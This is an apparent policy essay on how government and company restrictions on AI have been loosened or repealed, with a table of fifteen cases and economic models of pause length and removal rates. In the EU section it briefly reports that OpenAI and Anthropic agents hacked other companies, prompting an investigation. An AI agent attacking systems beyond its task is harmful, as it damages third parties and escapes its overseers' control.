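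A limit on future AI can hold even if people approve of current systems such as ChatGPT. In vitro fertilisation is widely accepted and has helped to create millions of children, yet editing the genes of an embryo that will become a child, which depends on IVF, remains taboo. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became children, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

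A taboo on more capable AI would have to be stricter than most. Korzekwa points out that a norm against nuclear reactors still prevents most of the feared harm even if a few are built, whereas a single AI system might cause a global disaster.

It would also need a line that people could recognise. An embryologist knows whether an embryo's genes have been edited, but a more capable AI model may look like an improved version of the last one. One candidate is "superintelligence". In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its wording may have raised that figure. Even people who accept the principle could disagree about which model had crossed the line, and developers would have an incentive to say that theirs had not.

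## What happened to AI restrictions once they were imposed

No government has forbidden developing superintelligence, but governments and AI companies have restricted less powerful systems since 2019. Many of those restrictions have changed. The table lists fifteen restrictions that a government or developer adopted or formally proposed and whose later history is on record. It leaves out chip export controls and pledges against military use because rivalry between states played a larger part in them.

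| Restriction | What it limited | What changed | Who pressed for the change | Reason given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's GPT-2**, February 2019 | Release of its largest language model | OpenAI released it in November 2019 | Outside researchers | No strong evidence of misuse | Ended |
| **California**, January 2020 | Face recognition on police body cameras | The three-year limit ran out in January 2023 | Police groups | Usefulness to investigators | Expired |
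| **New Orleans**, December 2020 | Police use of face recognition | The city allowed it for serious crimes in July 2022 | The mayor and the police | Violent crime | Loosened |
| **Virginia**, July 2021 | Face recognition by local police | The state allowed it for listed purposes from July 2022 | Police | Solving crimes | Loosened |
| **New York City schools**, January 2023 | ChatGPT on school devices and networks | The schools chancellor dropped the ban in May 2023 | Educators | Value for teaching | Ended |
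| **Italy**, March 2023 | ChatGPT's use of Italians' data | The regulator lifted its block in April 2023 | OpenAI and some politicians | OpenAI's compliance | Ended |
| **Anthropic**, September 2023 | Training models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional in February 2026 | Its own leaders | Rivals would not pause | Loosened |
| **US executive order**, October 2023 | Training very large models without telling the government | Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Trump and allies in the technology industry | Innovation | Repealed |
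| **OpenAI**, December 2023 | Release of dangerous models without safeguards | OpenAI added an exception for rivals' conduct in April 2025 | Its own leaders | Rivals might not use safeguards | Loosened |
| **EU high-risk rules**, 2024 | AI in hiring, credit, policing and other sensitive uses | Legislators delayed them by 12–16 months in 2026 | European companies, technology firms and the US government | Late standards and competitiveness | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
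| **EU rules for general-purpose models**, 2024 | Sale of models without documentation or, for the largest, safety testing | Nothing, although companies sought a delay | European companies | Competitiveness | In force |
| **Colorado's AI Act**, May 2024 | AI that discriminates in decisions about jobs, loans and housing | The state delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 | Businesses and the governor | Cost and complexity | Replacement starts in January 2027 |
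| **California's SB 1047**, 2024 | Release of models with an unreasonable risk of disaster | The governor vetoed it, then signed a disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025 | Developers and investors | Poor targeting | SB 53 in force |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, June 2025 | The same | The governor negotiated disclosure duties in its place | The governor and the technology industry | Consistency with California | Starts in January 2027 |
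| **State AI laws as a whole** | Many uses of AI and some frontier development | Congress has refused to override them | Trump and AI companies | A single national standard | In force |

Eleven of the fifteen restrictions in the table ended or became weaker after adoption. Two more lost their strongest provision before they became law, and two have held so far. These proportions are a poor guide to how often AI rules erode, because lawyers and journalists write more about rules that change than about rules that stay the same. The table omits Illinois's law on AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026 according to AI Law Tracker, because it has hardly any later history.

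Most of the fifteen also concerned particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. A few could have held back frontier development, but none is known to have stopped a training run. SB 1047, Colorado's original act and Europe's high-risk rules never took effect, so nobody knows how they would have fared in practice.

### Two short bans on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, after a data breach exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the regulator also objected to how little OpenAI told people about how it used their data. In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the block, which included showing Italians a privacy notice before they signed up and having them declare that they were over 18. OpenAI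 made the changes quickly, and the service returned on 28 April.

The obvious explanation for the end of Italy's block on ChatGPT is that OpenAI complied with the regulator's demands, but the block was also unpopular. Italians had lost a tool they were already using, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the decision disproportionate. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, while more Italians used software to get around internet blocks.

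The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noticed that the regulator's tone was much friendlier at the end of the block and suggested that criticism might have been one reason. The firm also pointed out that OpenAI's changes had not settled one of the main questions behind the block, which was whether the company had a lawful basis for using the personal data in its training material. Still, OpenAI's cooperation probably helped. When the same regulator questioned the Chinese developers of the DeepSeek chatbot in January 2025, they replied that European law did not apply to them, and the regulator blocked their service too.

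The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to PPC Land. The judge ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that in practice this was as bad for the regulator as losing on the substance.

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 because staff worried about cheating and wrong answers. Four months later the chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban and wrote that the schools had acted out of hasty fear and overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. The ban had never done much, because pupils with phones could still use ChatGPT. OpenAI had little revenue to gain from the schools at the time, so ChatGPT's usefulness seems a better explanation for the reversal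 than lobbying.

### Face recognition and fear of crime

New Orleans banned police from using face recognition in December 2020, when many American cities were trying to limit police powers after George Floyd's murder. By mid-2022 the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country. The mayor and the police asked for the technology back, and the council voted four to two to let officers use it to investigate violent crimes and some other serious offences.

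Virginia moved in the same direction even faster. In 2021 its legislature barred local police from using face recognition unless a later law specifically allowed it, and it passed such a law the next year. Police may now use the technology for listed purposes, with software that has scored at least 98% accuracy across all demographic groups in federal tests. The standard addressed one of the original worries, that the software made more mistakes with black faces, so new evidence about the risk may have contributed to the change.

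Police contracts for face recognition are small compared with the money in frontier AI, so profit explains little here. The police wanted the technology for their own use, and voters who feared crime supported them. A restriction on AI could similarly be loosened because a public agency wants the system, even if its developer hardly lobbies.

California's limit on face recognition in body cameras expired without a repeal vote. Its supporters had accepted a three-year term to get it passed, and their bill to renew it failed. An expiry date removes the usual advantage of an existing rule, because the rule's supporters have to win a majority again to keep it.

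Loosening a rule did not always satisfy the people who had asked for the change. New Orleans's 2022 ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition to search for a particular suspect, but not to scan everyone who walked past. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that the city's police had for about two years received automatic alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned faces in the street.

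### Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act requires extra safeguards, such as risk management and human oversight, for high-risk systems, meaning those that affect people's safety or rights. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz asked the European Commission for a two-year pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). The request covered both the high-risk rules and the separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, according to Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025).

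The European Commission at first showed no interest in a general delay to the EU's AI rules, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) describes the proposal as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. The European Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

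Legislators gave a more practical reason in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that made the change. They said that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The history supports them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to begin. Companies could legally have complied without standards, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

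Late standards cannot fully explain the delay, because the April deadline had already passed when the Commission turned the executives down. Pressure from companies and from Washington probably helped to change its mind. But the Commission was also loosening many other rules at the time. According to the Council of the European Union, the delay was part of a series of ten packages that also covered farming, chemicals and environmental reporting. Officials who were worried about Europe's whole economy might have delayed the AI rules even if AI had been an ordinary product.

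The companies did not get everything they wanted. The high-risk rules were delayed by 16 months for systems sold on their own and by a year for those built into products, while the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The companies that organised had more at stake in the high-risk rules, since manufacturers and airlines use AI but seldom train large models. The general-purpose rules fall mainly on American developers, whom European politicians have less reason to protect.

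Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It has yet to use its stronger powers against either.

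The same regulation also banned AI systems that produce realistic nude images of real people without their consent. Legislators added the ban after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. Europe could add this restriction quickly, during a campaign to loosen other AI rules, because the harm had identifiable victims and few respectable companies wanted to defend the product.

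In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave legislators more time, without fixing the act's real faults. If she is right, companies will have the same complaints in late 2027, and if most of the standards are still missing, they will have the same excuse for another delay.

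### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they delayed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and that a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026.

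Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, which they passed within two weeks by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), requires companies to tell people when software helps to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the case. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

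Whether this was a retreat depends on which part of the law matters most. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the replacement drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments that businesses had complained about. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favourably, as a shift in focus from the technology to the results of using it. A person turned down for a flat may find the right to human review more useful than an impact assessment in a company's files. But companies no longer have to look for discrimination before it happens, and people who are treated unfairly may never suspect it.

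Colorado had the same governor and the same party in control throughout, so a change of state government cannot explain the new law. Poor drafting of the original act is a more plausible explanation, since its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored the replacement, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified for the replacement, according to a committee record of the Colorado General Assembly. They may also have feared ending up with no law at all, since xAI was in court and Trump had singled out Colorado's law for criticism.

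In October 2026 technology firms, banks and others were still asking Colorado's attorney general to reconsider the rules for applying the new law, partly because they had so little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

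### From limits to disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage, and required them to be able to shut such a model down. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

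Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost, and so could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. But SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 FLOP, so bad targeting cannot have been the decisive objection. The larger difference between the bills is that SB 53 lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes its plans and follows them, which costs the developer much less than being unable to sell a model.

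New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releasing models that carried an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with duties close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

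These two laws are the best evidence that American states will regulate frontier AI despite the industry's money, and so far they have avoided the delays that Colorado's act suffered. But before either was signed, legislators removed the provisions that could have cost developers the most. AI's economic value would explain this pattern, since developers have little reason to spend heavily fighting a duty to publish documents. Uncertainty about the risks would also explain it, since a governor who does not know which models are dangerous might sensibly collect information first and set limits later. If Callander is right, though, the industry may by then be strong enough to block those limits.

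### Companies' promises to pause or withhold models

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Two graduate students published their own copy in August, after which withholding the model achieved little. OpenAI released it in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Commercial value can hardly have driven the release, because OpenAI was not selling its models then. The following year, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and charged for access. In that case, money was a reason to withhold a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

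Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional version. It now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It replaced the old commitment with regular public reports on risk and a published plan for safety work.

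Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. These points may all be true, but they were also foreseeable in 2023. The biggest change was in how much business Anthropic stood to lose by keeping its promise. A small company with few customers would have lost very little by pausing, but by 2026 a pause would have handed rivals a large and fast-growing business.

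OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, specifies which safeguards a dangerous model must have before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might relax these requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It promised to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the decision and remain more careful than the other developer.

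Commercial competition explains these two changes better than it explains any other in the table. They are also the cases closest to a halt on frontier training. But the promises bound only the companies that made them, and Anthropic's main complaint was that its rivals had made no such commitment. A law that bound every developer would remove that complaint, at least within one country.

### Attempts to override state laws

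The clearest repeal resulted from a change of government. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. The Republican Party promised to scrap the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Filing reports had cost developers almost nothing, so they gained little directly from the repeal. Some investors who supported Trump had attacked the order mainly because they expected heavier rules to follow it.

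That left the states as the main source of American AI rules, and the industry's allies in Washington tried to stop the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. On the simplest version of the early-failure argument, the ban should have passed, because Republicans controlled both chambers, the White House wanted it and large AI companies had lobbied for national rules.

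The opposition was unusually well organised. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their own powers, children's groups wanted protection from chatbots, and musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a state law against imitating their voices. State officials are a concentrated interest, which gives state AI laws defenders that a single federal rule would lack. Some senators may have cared more about states' rights than about AI, and the vote was lopsided partly because a compromise between two Republicans had collapsed, so the 99 votes are not a measure of support for strict regulation.

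An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on judges and on how much states want the money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that federal agencies cannot erase these laws either and has opposed each attempt to do so since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

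Congress took up the question again in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) explains in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In return for overriding state laws, it would subject OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

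Congress had not overridden the states by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, with some chance of a national standard. Such a standard would not necessarily loosen restrictions. A federal law along the lines of the June draft would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act but also require outside auditors to inspect frontier developers twice a year, which neither state law does.

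## How long restrictions last and what that means for caution

Government restrictions on AI are too recent to show how long a limit on frontier systems would last. A simple model can still illustrate how much a limit's duration matters, though its numbers are not forecasts.

### A constant removal rate

The removal rate, r, is the yearly chance that a restriction still in force ends, whether by repeal or quieter erosion. If r is constant, the restriction lasts 1/r years on average and survives for T years with probability e^(−rT). At r = 0.2, it lasts 5 years on average and has about a 14% chance of surviving for 10 years. At r = 0.05, the average rises to 20 years and the 10-year survival chance to about 61%.

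Let p be the chance that AI is dangerous, b the yearly benefit of the restriction if it is, and c the yearly cost if it is not. The restriction's expected net value is

pb/r − (1 − p)c/r = [pb − (1 − p)c]/r

If b is $1,000 billion, c is $200 billion and p, the chance of danger, is 20%, the restriction is worth $40 billion a year. Over its lifetime, that comes to $800 billion at the low removal rate and $200 billion at the high one. If p is only 10%, the restriction loses $80 billion a year, for a total loss of $1,600 billion at the low rate and $400 billion at the high one. Faster erosion reduces the total gain or loss but never turns a gain into a loss or the reverse. With these costs and benefits, the restriction is worth having if the chance of danger is above 16.7%, however long it lasts.

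The model therefore doesn't support the idea that governments can be extra cautious because needless rules wear away. Erosion would reduce both the harm from a mistaken rule and the protection that rules provide by the same proportion.

Real restrictions have different removal rates. If half of them had a rate of 0.2 per year and half a rate of 0.05, 63% would be gone within ten years. But about 82% of the survivors would have the lower rate, and survivors would last another 17 years on average. A study of old rules would therefore make restrictions seem much more durable than a study of new ones would.

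### When protection has to last

The formula assumes that each year of restriction does some good by itself. That may be wrong if researchers need the time to work out how to make AI safe. In the extreme case, a restriction that ends before they finish provides no protection.

| Years researchers need | Chance the rule lasts at r = 0.05 | Chance the rule lasts at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 67% |
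| 5 | 78% | 37% |
| 10 | 61% | 14% |
| 20 | 37% | 2% |

Raising the removal rate from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the cost of a needless rule by 75%, however long researchers need. It cuts the expected protection by 95% if they need 20 years, 78% if they need ten, and 26% if they need two. Erosion therefore makes a restriction much less worthwhile if researchers need 20 years, leaves it about as worthwhile as before if they need ten, and makes it more worthwhile if they need two.

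In general, the ratio of benefit to cost is highest when r = 1/T, so that the restriction lasts on average as long as the research takes. This is one reason to prefer a halt of a few years, which Carlsmith considers feasible, over one that has to last for decades. The assumption that research helps only if it is finished is too strict, though, since unfinished research would probably still make AI somewhat safer.

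### Whether removal follows the evidence

So far the removal rate has been the same whether AI is safe or dangerous. If people learn which it is, the rates should differ. Write r_safe and r_danger for the two rates, and go back to assuming that each year of restriction does some good. The expected net value becomes

pb/r_danger − (1 − p)c/r_safe

With the same costs and benefits as before, the restriction is worth imposing if the chance of danger is above these levels:

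| Removal rate if AI is safe | Removal rate if AI is dangerous | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Any rate | The same rate | 16.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 44.4% |

A government should restrict AI even if it thinks danger is quite unlikely, provided that needless restrictions end four times as fast as necessary ones. If necessary restrictions end faster, it should restrict AI only when it thinks the chance of danger is at least almost 50%.

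Economic value could make a rule fall faster when it is needed more. The most capable systems may be both the most profitable and the most dangerous, so developers would push hardest against the most important limits. The recombinant DNA rules were loosened after reassuring evidence, but the encryption controls were loosened over the security agencies' objections. Caution depends most on how closely decisions to lift restrictions follow the evidence of risk, and the average lifespan of restrictions is a poor measure of that.

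### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Restrictions can be lifted in response to evidence only if evidence becomes available. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it accumulates over time. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology has such uses. If that probability starts at 20%, and any disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

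A planner in this model lets the least risky industries adopt the new technology first and the others later. In an example where half the industries could not switch back to the old technology, which grows by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities and a delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only if a disaster would cost an industry more than the technology earns it. In that case, the value that makes firms fight a restriction also gives society a stronger reason to keep it. But the model works only for growth below its 4% discount rate, so it does not apply to the explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider.

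Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms appear only when people use a technology, so people can't learn about them by waiting. For example, a technology might bring $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but have a 30% chance of also doing $4 billion of damage in each. Its expected loss is $0.2 billion per period. But if everyone uses it for one period, they find out whether it is harmful. There is a 70% chance that they can safely keep using it, which is worth $0.63 billion if they discount the second period by 10%. The trial is therefore worthwhile if they can stop when the technology proves harmful. If they can't, the risk of a second harmful period adds an expected cost of $0.81 billion, which makes the trial not worthwhile.

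In the table, optimists are people who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and pessimists are people who would not.

| | Users can switch back | Users cannot switch back |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms appear only in use** | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and some pessimists should try it |
| **Tests or time reveal harms** | No change | Optimists should slow down |

Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. Many of these appear only once AI is in use, and a government can often reverse its decision to allow that use. The danger of an AI system that escaped human control would also become apparent in use, but it might be impossible to recall the system. Even when adoption is technically reversible, it can become politically irreversible because, as Callander argues, an industry gains power as it grows.

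Neither model justifies a ban that also stops research into the danger, since its removal rate would then depend almost entirely on politics.

### How long to pause, and who should do it

Safety research can reduce the danger as well as reveal it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom weighs that benefit against the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. He considers only people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that safe superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. Compared with never launching superintelligence, launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97%.

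It is often best to delay launch, but usually not for long. If the initial risk is 20% and research halves it every year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 2.6 years. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.3 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Counting the lives of future generations could justify much longer delays, since extinction would prevent all of them.

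In a more elaborate version, developers repeatedly test a finished system. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four tests in five, and one with an 80% chance fails four in five. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after a run of failures, which a fixed launch date would not allow. But the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and Bostrom stresses that they help only if the people in charge act on the results.

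*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), an economics paper on pacing AI, finds that even a short pause could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Pausing for a year at the start, and moving the computing power from capability research to safety research, cuts that chance to 15%. If the safety research achieved nothing, the pause would increase the danger, because existing models could still cause a catastrophe during it. These figures depend on the forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But even at a removal rate of 0.2, a one-year pause would have an 82% chance of lasting its full term.

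Who imposes a pause affects how it ends. Bostrom compares three possibilities:

- A leading developer could use up its lead on extra safety work. The pause would end when a competitor caught up, so it could hardly become permanent, but it might last only a few months.
- A government could impose a moratorium. It could last longer, and Bostrom thinks it would be likelier to outlive its purpose if a popular movement against AI had demanded it than if officials had chosen it for practical reasons. An exemption for national security could also push the work into the military.
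- Governments could agree on an international ban. If they enforced it tightly, AI development could not continue anywhere, which would make the ban more effective and also more likely to become permanent. If they did not, the least cooperative states would carry on.

Each step down the list lowers the rate at which restrictions are removed, whether AI is safe or dangerous. None of the steps makes removal follow the evidence. Whether it does depends more on how the rule is written.

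### Expiry dates and renewal votes

A restriction that expires every three years unless renewed, with an 80% chance of renewal each time, lasts 15 years on average. It still has only a 51% chance of lasting ten years, because that takes three renewals. Expiry dates would work very well if legislators had a 90% chance of renewing a necessary rule and a 30% chance of renewing a needless one, because necessary rules would then last 30 years on average and needless ones about four.

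An expiry date did not prevent lock-in in Switzerland, where voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in 2005. The government funded a national research programme on the crops' benefits and risks, which reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment. Parliament had this evidence in time but extended the moratorium anyway, and by 2021 it had approved four extensions. Swiss farmers had little to gain from the crops and could advertise their produce as free of genetic modification, so few people pressed for change.

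American restrictions on editing human embryos have also survived repeated votes. Since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of embryos with heritable genetic changes. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the provision, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The restriction is easy to renew because it is part of a bill Congress must pass to fund the government.

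Other restrictions have lapsed at the first opportunity, as California's limit on face recognition in police cameras did. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. Researchers evaluating the ban for the Justice Department had predicted that renewing it would have a small effect at best, so the lapse was consistent with the evidence, but opposition from gun owners' groups probably mattered more.

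These cases are too few to estimate a renewal rate, but they suggest that the main effect of an expiry date is to let whichever side is better organised at the time of the vote decide. For frontier AI, that would probably be the developers. A government worried about lock-in could still set an expiry date, but the restriction should last at least as long as the safety work needs. The government could also require an independent risk assessment before the vote, although the Swiss parliament ignored the one it had.

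### Agencies and adjustable thresholds

The independent agency that Callander recommends would slow the removal of both necessary and needless rules. It might also end up serving the industry it regulated, as Callander warns, or refuse nearly everything for fear of blame. Congress did not order the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power until 2024. A legislature could require an AI agency to consider the drawbacks of refusal from the start.

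An agency can also revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends letting a regulator define which models count as frontier models. Its example is the $100 million cost threshold in California's SB 1047. A few months after the governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek's model was also far below the bill's compute threshold, so a regulator would have needed the power to change both thresholds to cover it.

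Some parts of a definition are harder to adjust than others. Winter and Bullock point out that the EU's AI Office can update much of what counts as a risky general-purpose model, but the AI Act requires the office to regulate models rather than companies. This has left developers unsure when a modified model becomes a new one with its own legal duties.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a mathematical argument for adjustable limits. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that might be harmful, and nobody can undo the scaling. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case outcome by setting a cap and adjusting it as information arrives. If the company has private evidence of danger, it may choose to stay below the cap, which also benefits society.

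Among policies with that guarantee, this moving cap is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. A regulator that had promised a fixed limit for ten years might learn in the third year that the limit was too strict, and would then have good reason to break the promise. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator wants what is best for society. A threshold that officials can easily change is also easy for companies to lobby over, as happened with the American limits on computer exports. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting the agency tighten a threshold quickly but requiring it to publish evidence before loosening one.

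Limiting the risk directly would avoid having to guess the right threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. Li Gan shows that if a rule fixes how much computing power goes to safety research, everyone knows when new models will arrive, but the danger depends on how productive the research is. Under a cap on the danger, unproductive research leads to a longer delay instead. That delay could exceed a country's lead over its rivals, and pressure to abandon the cap would then be strongest when safety research was going badly.

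### Conditions for lifting a restriction

A restriction can also include a condition for ending it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. Development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. A moratorium therefore puts the burden of making that case on developers, who are better able to carry it than the public. It also increases the risk of lock-in, especially if nobody has said what would count as a compelling case.

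Conditions for lifting a restriction work best when someone can meet them, but they also have to concern the danger itself. When the US government paused its funding for certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014, it said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after the health department published a procedure for reviewing such experiments. The condition gave officials a clear way to end the pause, but they could meet it without showing that the experiments had become safer.

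The ban on commercial whaling was tied more closely to the danger it addressed, the depletion of whale stocks. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling from 1986 and promised to reassess stocks by 1990. Its scientists later concluded that some minke whale populations could support limited hunting. That did not settle the matter, because members no longer agreed on what the ban was for. Many had come to oppose whaling altogether, and lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

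Supporters of an AI moratorium could have the same trouble. Some want it to last until researchers can control more capable systems, while others want to protect jobs or never build superintelligence. If the law named the tests a system had to pass and the body that would judge them, evidence could settle at least the question of control. Bostrom doubts that legislators could write such criteria precisely enough in advance. Legislators could instead require the judges to publish criteria before each stage of development and explain any later change, so that outsiders could see whether the evidence had improved or the judges had lowered the standard.
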